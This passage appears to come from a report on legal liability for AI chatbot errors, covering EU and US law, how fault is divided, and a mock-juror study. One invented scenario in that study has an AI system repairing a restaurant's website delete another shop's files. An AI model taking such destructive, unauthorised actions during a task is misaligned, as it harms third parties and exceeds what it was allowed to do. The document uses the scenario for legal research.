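The patient may not need the last presumption. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction, and a log showing that a clinic's chatbot recommended taking a weekly drug every day is arguably just as clear. If the log is missing, a court could presume a defect for that reason, provided the law required the product to keep a log.

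The last presumption is more useful against the model's provider, because the patient cannot examine the model. She would only have to show that a defect was likely, without explaining how the model works or how its characteristics make her case difficult to prove. Reed Smith says Finland and Sweden propose wording that may make this presumption easier to obtain, but doubts that the directive allows it.

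### Joint liability and recourse

If several companies are liable for the same harm, the patient can collect the whole sum from any of them. The provider's liability cap and the clinic's terms of use do not affect her claim, because no contract can limit liability to an injured person under the directive. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce her compensation, but her own carelessness can, for example if she read the correct dose in the leaflet and ignored it.

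| Possible defendant | Why it may be liable | Its best argument |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | ordered the chatbot and offers it under its own name | the fault lay in information and not in the software |
| Integrator | developed the chatbot | its work left the chatbot as safe as people could expect, or the clinic later changed it |
| Model provider | made a component | the model was not defective, or the clinic's design caused the defect |
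| Importer or EU representative of the American provider | answers for a manufacturer outside the EU | it does not have that role, or the provider has a defence |

A mere distributor is liable only if it fails to name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the patient's request. The directive also leaves her free to sue the clinic for negligence or breach of contract under national law.

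The company that pays can then seek recourse from the others under national law. Suppose the clinic pays the patient €200,000, and a court would assign 50 percent of the responsibility to the provider, 30 percent to a firm that supplied the search program, and 20 percent to the clinic. If the other two pay their full shares, the clinic recovers €160,000 and bears the remaining €40,000.

The directive makes an exception for software firms that were micro or small enterprises when they put their component on the market, which roughly means fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. Such a firm can agree with the company that integrates its component that it will owe no recourse. If the search firm had done so, the clinic would recover only €100,000. The exception is meant to support small innovators and does not affect the patient. It does not obviously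 cover an integrator that builds the entire chatbot, because that firm supplies the whole product rather than a component.

It is unclear whether a large provider can obtain the same protection by contract, but a cap on its liability probably works against the clinic wherever national law permits it. The directive leaves recourse to national law, and its ban on contractual limits protects only the injured person. The opposing argument is that the directive would not need a special rule for small firms if every firm were free to exclude recourse. If the provider's cap were €12,000 and the search firm had its waiver, the clinic would bear €188,000 of the loss.

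### The misquoted fare

Suppose an airline's chatbot quotes a passenger €180 for a flight, and she relies on the answer, misses a cheaper alternative and ends up paying €320. She has no claim under the directive, which covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of private data. The recitals expressly exclude discrimination, breaches of privacy and pure economic loss, which is what the passenger suffered. The patient can claim her lost wages because they result from an injury.

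Even if the airline admitted that its software was defective, she would still have to rely on national contract law, a claim for carelessly given information, or consumer law. Since 2022, the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices has required member states to give consumers individual remedies, including compensation, though in Germany compensation still depends on fault.

This limit excludes most of the disputes that deployers of customer-service chatbots are likely to face. The practical justification is that a single software error can cause small financial losses to millions of people, and strict liability for all those losses could be hard to insure. But the passenger is no better able than the patient to inspect the chatbot, so the problems of proof that led to the reform do not easily justify the exclusion.

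### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act gives companies duties and lets authorities enforce them, but it does not give victims a claim for damages. A company that breaks the rules for chatbots can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and none of that money goes to the person misled. People can complain to the authorities, and a breach may help them in a lawsuit under another law. Under the Product Liability Directive, for example, a breach of a mandatory safety requirement can lead a court to presume that the product is defective.

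The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems that select job applicants or assess entitlement to public benefits, but not ordinary customer-service chatbots. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks and test for accuracy, while deployers must follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to give those who build on them documentation about the model's capabilities and limitations. The documentation could help a deployer decide what to test, though a general description of hallucination would add little to the warnings in providers' terms.

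Customising a model changes a company's role in different ways under the two laws:

| What the company does | Role under the AI Act | Position under the Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Adds its logo to a finished, ordinary chatbot | deployer | manufacturer, if it presents itself as the maker |
| Adds its logo to a finished high-risk system | provider of the system | manufacturer, if it presents itself as the maker |
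| Writes a prompt within the intended purpose | no change | no change |
| Writes a prompt that creates a high-risk use | provider of the system | manufacturer, if the change is also a substantial modification |
| Builds a chatbot on a rented model, or has one built, and offers it under its own name | provider of the system | manufacturer |
| Retrains the model extensively | may become provider of the modified model | manufacturer, if the change is a substantial modification |

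A system prompt alone cannot make a deployer the provider of the underlying model, because the prompt is not part of the model as Sun and colleagues define it. Under the rough test in the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Writing a prompt requires no training, and few deployers' fine-tuning would come near that threshold.

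Changing a prompt can, however, make an organization the provider of a high-risk system. Suppose a city licenses a general-purpose chatbot to answer questions about library hours, then rewrites the prompt so that the chatbot assesses who qualifies for housing benefit. The city takes on the provider's duties even though it wrote no code. The original vendor is no longer the provider of that system, but it must supply information and technical help unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

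### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

The Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The notice must be clear and appear no later than the first interaction. Under the Act's timetable, this duty took effect on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act to postpone the rules for high-risk systems and give existing generative systems more time to mark their output as artificial, but it did not propose changing the duty to disclose a chatbot.

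The duty falls on the system's provider. A clinic that commissions a chatbot and offers it under its own name is the provider, so it must ensure the notice appears. A clinic that subscribes to a finished chatbot can expect the vendor to include the notice. If the clinic removes it or gives the chatbot a human name and photograph, the clinic risks breaching consumer law by misleading patients, even if the vendor did everything correctly.

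A notice saying "You are chatting with an AI assistant" meets the disclosure requirement but does not tell the passenger that the fare may be wrong, so the airline cannot treat compliance as proof that it took reasonable care. A missing notice could help the passenger in a claim for careless information, because someone who thinks they are talking to an employee has more reason to rely on the answer.

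### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the Commission proposed another law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to claim damages based on fault, including for financial loss or discrimination where national law allowed such claims. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output.

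The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between Parliament and the member states. Critics of the proposal, including much of the technology industry, thought the new Product Liability Directive and the AI Act were enough, and that a third law would add cost and uncertainty before anyone knew how the first two worked. The Commission was also trying to reduce regulation at the time to make European companies more competitive.

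Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, opposed the withdrawal, as did consumer organisations. They argued that victims and companies would face different fault rules in each of the 27 member states. Their case is strongest for harm that the Product Liability Directive excludes. For example, a job applicant rejected by a high-risk system because of her age has no claim under that directive and may be unable to find out how the system reached its decision.

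The proposal would have done much less for the airline passenger. An ordinary fare chatbot is not high-risk, so she could not have used the special right to evidence. She would have had to prove that the airline was careless, which is usually the hardest part of such a case. For a system that is not high-risk, a court would have presumed the link between that carelessness and the chatbot's answer only if the link was excessively difficult to prove.

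## How fault is divided among provider, deployer and user

The European directive lets an injured patient collect her whole loss from any company that is liable for it. American states have no common rule on this, and they also differ on how much compensation a victim loses for being partly at fault. California and Colorado have recently added special rules for AI.

### Dividing a loss of $100,000

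Suppose a small insurance broker's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that her travel policy covers surgery abroad, so she buys no other cover and later has to pay a $100,000 hospital bill. A jury assigns 60 percent of the fault to the broker, which never tested the chatbot on this question. It assigns 30 percent to the model's provider, which knew the model often ignored instructions to quote documents but told nobody. It assigns the remaining 10 percent to the customer because she did not open the policy linked in the reply.

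Under comparative negligence, the court deducts her share of the fault from the damages, so she is entitled to $90,000. Most states follow this rule, though many give nothing to a victim who bears half or more of the fault. Under contributory negligence, which only a handful of states still follow, any fault on her part defeats the whole claim. In *Coleman v. Soccer Association of Columbia* (2013), Maryland's highest court declined to abolish that rule.

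States also differ on who owes the $90,000. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share, $60,000 for the broker and $30,000 for the provider. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $90,000 from either. The difference hardly matters to her while both companies can pay, but it matters a great deal if the broker goes bankrupt:

| Rule | Example | Both can pay | Broker is insolvent |
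|---|---|---:|---:|
| Joint and several liability | Massachusetts | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Joint and several liability only above 50% fault | Texas | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| Several liability, with the unpaid share divided among the others | Oregon | $90,000 | $75,000 |
| Several liability | Nevada | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| Contributory negligence | Maryland | $0 | $0 |

In the first row, the provider pays three times its share and cannot recover the extra $60,000 from the broker, which has no money. Texas tries to prevent this by making a company pay other parties' shares only if it bears most of the fault. Here only the broker meets that condition, so the customer cannot collect the broker's share from anyone.

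Oregon's method splits the broker's unpaid $60,000 between the provider and the customer three to one, in proportion to their fault, so the provider pays another $45,000 and the customer loses another $15,000. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, American law usually divides an insolvent party's share in proportion to fault and rarely in equal parts. But Oregon's statute covers only injury, death and property damage, so a court might not apply it to a purely financial loss.

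California mixes these approaches. Defendants are jointly liable for financial losses but only severally liable for harm such as pain. In *Ambriz v. Kress* (1983), a California court approved dividing an insolvent defendant's share between another defendant and the claimant, a driver who was partly to blame. Under that approach, the insurance customer would also receive $75,000.

Somebody has to bear the broker's share, and the only candidates are the provider, with 30 percent of the fault, and the customer, with 10 percent. Joint and several liability places that share on the provider, which can seem harsh but protects the party less at fault.

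This assumes that the provider owed the customer a duty of care, which is doubtful when she has lost only money. Without that duty, the provider is not liable, and the jury divides the fault between the broker and the customer. If it kept the same ratio of six to one, the broker would owe her about $86,000. If the broker were insolvent, she could not recover the money from anyone else.

Several liability also gives the broker a reason to blame a provider the customer has not sued. Many states let a jury assign fault to a company that is not part of the lawsuit. If this jury assigned the provider its 30 percent, the customer would collect only $60,000 and would have to sue the provider to recover the rest.

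### What California's AB 316 changes

California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*. The text reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence, so it applies to providers, integrators and deployers. They cannot defend themselves by blaming the AI's autonomy, but they may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

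This would apply to a chatbot that misinforms customers, since the text is not limited to physical injuries or particular industries. But it only removes a defence, so the insurance customer would still have to prove negligence. The broker could still blame the provider, the integrator or the customer herself, but could not sensibly ask the jury to assign a share of fault to the chatbot, which is neither a person nor an entity.

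The defence was never common, and *AB 316* (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025) found no case in which it had succeeded. The analysis described only one attempt, the separate-entity argument attributed to Air Canada, which the airline may never have made. The bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, had more serious harm in mind, and when the bill was signed she referred to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

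The industry association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence about causation or another company's fault. In September 2025, the Senate amended the bill to clarify which defences and evidence remained available.

Under AB 316, a company may not tell the jury that its chatbot acted on its own, but it may say that it tested 2,000 questions and could not have foreseen this answer. The distinction is narrow because both arguments rest on the fact that nobody chose the words. In a negligence case, the law will therefore probably change how lawyers phrase the defence more often than it changes the result. It would be more effective against the argument that failed in Hamm, where the clinic denied that the false answers were its own conduct.

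### Colorado's rule for discrimination claims

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* became law on 14 May 2026 and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It expressly divides fault between companies, but only in discrimination lawsuits where an automated system influenced an important decision about someone's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, healthcare or essential public services.

In such a lawsuit, the court divides liability between "developers" and "deployers" according to their relative fault. The Colorado statute does not create joint and several liability, but it preserves it where existing law allows it. Developers are liable only for uses they intended, marketed, configured or agreed to. An applicant in Derek Mobley's position would probably no longer have to argue that the software vendor was the employers' agent, because the statute names developers as possible defendants.

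The law also voids contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination. A broad indemnity like the one in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement would be void in these cases, unless the developer supplied the required documentation and the deployer used the system in a way the developer never intended. The law does not mention liability caps. A deployer could argue that a low cap works as an indemnity, but the law does not otherwise restrict business contracts.

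This law does not cover an ordinary chatbot that gives wrong information. A wrong answer about a fee is not discrimination. The law also excludes chatbots that answer questions or make recommendations if nobody configured, marketed or intended them for use in important decisions of this kind and a usage policy prohibits using their output that way.

A deployer could lose this exclusion because of its system prompt. Suppose a bank's chatbot explains loan terms. If the bank rewrites the prompt so that the chatbot asks about income and turns away weak applicants, the bank has configured it for lending decisions. An applicant whom the chatbot rejected because of her age could then benefit from the law's rule on dividing fault, but someone to whom it only quoted the wrong interest rate could not.

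The maker of a general-purpose model may not count as a developer, because the law exempts a company that had no actual knowledge that someone else had built its component into a decision-making system. In practice, the "developer" that shares the fault will often be an integrator or a specialised software vendor.

### New York's pending bills

The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would bar a chatbot's "proprietor" from disclaiming liability when materially wrong information causes a user financial loss. A proprietor is whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, including a government body, but not a developer that licenses its technology to the proprietor. Under this definition, New York City would have been the proprietor of MyCity's chatbot, and Microsoft probably would not have been.

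The proprietor would have to ensure that the chatbot's answers match its formal policies, and it could not avoid liability by telling users they are talking to a machine. But it would not be liable if it corrected the information and substantially cured the harm within 30 days of receiving notice. The broadband company, for instance, could cure the harm by waiving the €240 fee. The drafting is a little unclear, because a ban on disclaiming liability seems to assume that some other rule creates that liability.

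Under the bill, the deployer alone would be liable to the customer. It could still seek recourse from the provider under their contract, though that may be worth little. BillTrack50's *NY S05668* (2025) lists no step after the bill's return to committee in January 2026. A second bill, SB 7263, would let people sue over chatbots that give advice reserved for lawyers and other licensed professionals. Like the first bill, it exempts developers that only license the technology to others, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*.

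### What mock jurors did with the AI's share

Apportionment rules divide liability using percentages of fault that jurors choose, and some jurors want to blame the AI itself. In November 2026, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* reported an experiment on where that blame goes when the law does not allow jurors to assign fault to the AI.

The researchers recruited 199 Americans online. Each judged two of four invented cases, which produced 398 sets of answers. In one case, a fan cloned an influencer's voice with AI and other software, and a scammer used a recording to fake her kidnapping. In another, a man with kidney disease followed an AI diet plan and a friend's advice to fast. In the third, an editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system that later revealed parts of it to strangers. In the last, an AI system repairing a restaurant's website deleted a shop's files.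 The victim lost $100,000 in each case.

Participants in the experiment first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again. Finally, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money and divided the fault a third time, using a calculator that showed the effect.

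In the first phase, 190 participants passed a comprehension check in both cases, and 69 of them (36 percent) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. They did so more often when the deployer had contributed to the harm. Many may therefore have seen the AI's fault as an extension of the company's.

The researchers measured in two ways whether the AI's share "leaked" to the victim or the user in the second phase. One benchmark assumes that the deployer should inherit the entire share. The other assumes that everybody's share should grow in proportion. Three participants began with identical percentages in the novel case and then went different ways:

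| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Benchmark 1: deployer inherits the AI's share (and first participant's second answer) | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Benchmark 2: all shares grow in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | – |
| Second participant's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

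The second participant counts as a leak only by the first benchmark, while the third counts as a leak by both. Under comparative negligence, the third participant's answer would reduce the victim's award from $90,000 to $75,000.

Blame leaked in 71 of the 97 sets of answers that had blamed the AI (73 percent) by the first benchmark, and in 26 of 95 (27 percent) by the second. The second excludes two sets that gave the AI all the fault, which leaves nothing to scale up. The results differ so much because the benchmarks reflect different views of fairness. One participant reasoned that if a machine cannot be accountable, "its creator should bear the burden". Another thought that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility", which counts as a leak under the first benchmark.

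Both figures count sets of answers in which blame on the victim or the user rose by more than a small tolerance, not how much blame moved. The lower figure is better evidence that jurors shift blame onto people, because it excludes participants who only scaled up their earlier answers. Some of the shift may still have come from asking people to reconsider, since no comparison group answered a second time while still able to blame the AI. Participants also decided alone and all had a university degree, whereas real jurors deliberate and come from more varied backgrounds.

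A few percentage points of fault can greatly change what a defendant owes where liability depends on a threshold. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury assigned 19 percent of the fault to an employee and 45 percent to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the 64 percent total exceeded the 60 percent at which a Pennsylvania defendant must also pay the other defendants' shares. In the table, a deployer that inherits the AI's share reaches 55 percent and would owe the victim the full $90,000 in Texas. At 47 percent, it would owe $47,000, and the victim would have to collect the rest from a user who may have no money.

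### The case for joint and several liability

The researchers propose making careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable when they together cause an indivisible harm. Nevada and Oregon, which generally use several liability, already make a similar exception for pollution by hazardous substances. The proposal would protect a victim when blame moves from the AI to a user who cannot pay. The researchers acknowledge that the proposal would not help when blame moves only to the victim, as happened in 23 of the 97 sets, and that it could burden smaller AI companies.

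One objection is that jurors might invent a little fault for the deployer so that a sympathetic victim could collect full damages from it. The third phase tested this kind of behaviour for several rules. Of 258 sets of answers under a rule with a threshold, 10 crossed the threshold (3.9 percent), compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group (2.3 percent). One participant lowered the victim's share from 50 to 49 percent, just enough to save the claim, and gave almost the same explanation as before. Jurors therefore seem to manipulate percentages only rarely, though the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect for any single rule.

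The experiment's results apply only partly to a company's chatbot. In the experiment, the "user" prompts an AI system and thereby helps to harm someone else. A customer who asks a company's chatbot a question is both the user and the victim, so any blame assigned to her in either role reduces her award. Joint and several liability cannot restore that money, because it only helps her collect the defendants' shares.

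Simply adding the experiment's two figures together would be wrong, however. Uploading a friend's novel without permission is a better reason to blame someone than asking whether a policy covers surgery, so much less blame may shift to an ordinary customer.

The experiment also treated the provider and the deployer as one company, on the grounds that corporations are well placed to divide the risk by contract. That is doubtful for a small broker that has to accept a provider's standard terms and liability cap. A contract between the broker and the provider also cannot determine how much the customer collects if the broker goes bankrupt.

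If the provider were also a defendant, jurors could assign it the AI's share of the fault. An experiment could test whether they would take that share from the customer or from the deployer by giving jurors the insurance case and naming the provider as a defendant for only half of them. It could also vary whether the system prompt had told the chatbot to quote the policy, which would show whether careful instructions reduce the deployer's share and who is assigned the difference.

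### Who can prevent the error most cheaply?

Economists, unlike jurors, ask which division of liability would prevent the most harm for the least money. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* follows Steven Shavell's 1987 analysis of accident law, which places liability on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost.

The principle works well when one party can clearly prevent errors more easily than the others. A broker can delete last year's policy from its document folder in a minute, while the provider doesn't know that the folder exists. Only the provider can warn deployers before it changes a model. Customers usually need much more effort to prevent errors. If the broadband company's customers spent one minute checking each of its chatbot's 100,000 monthly replies, they would spend almost 1,700 hours a month, far more than the company would need to test the important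 questions.

It gives no single answer when two parties can each prevent part of the harm. Suppose a chatbot's errors would cost customers $100,000 a year. The deployer could test it for $10,000, and the provider could improve the model for $12,000:

| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Deployer | $10,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
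| Provider | $12,000 | $50,000 | $62,000 |
| Both | $22,000 | $20,000 | $42,000 |

The deployer can prevent losses at lower cost than the provider, but if it is liable for everything, the provider gains nothing by improving the model, and the result is the second row. The best result requires both to act. Dividing every loss between them may achieve this, but only if the shares are right. If the deployer always pays two thirds, improving the model costs the provider $12,000 and saves it only $10,000 (a third of the $30,000 reduction in losses), so the provider does nothing. With equal shares, the improvement saves the provider $15,000 and is worth making.

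A fully liable deployer could instead pay the provider to improve the model, since spending $12,000 would reduce losses by $30,000. This is the best economic argument for leaving the division of liability to contracts. In practice, though, the deployer would struggle to check what it had bought, and every other deployer would get the same improvement without paying.

Another solution is negligence law, which holds only careless companies liable. If the deployer is careful, the provider can either spend $12,000 on precautions or pay for the $50,000 in losses that occur without them. Each company then has a good reason to take care, whatever the other does. But customers bear the $20,000 in losses that remain when both companies are careful, and the court has to know which precautions were worth taking, which is very hard to judge from outside a model.

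*Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of AI agents that act on a person's accounts, has a similar limit. It recommends placing responsibility on whoever can best prevent, monitor or control a risk, but says its model "does not derive a unique liability rule". Instead, it divides responsibility by type of failure. For example, it holds the agent's provider responsible for actions outside the agent's authority and for missing logs, and the account holder responsible for fraudulent instructions and for knowingly overriding required warnings.

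That approach requires someone to find out which failure occurred. When this is too difficult, Hilbert suggests borrowing from American law on polluted land, under which each contributor has to prove that it should not pay. He also suggests the American vaccine fund as a model. It gets its money from a tax on each dose and often compensates people without finding that the vaccine caused their injury. A similar fund for chatbot errors could pay a €240 claim without an expensive investigation. But if careful and careless companies paid the same levy, neither would save money by preventing errors.
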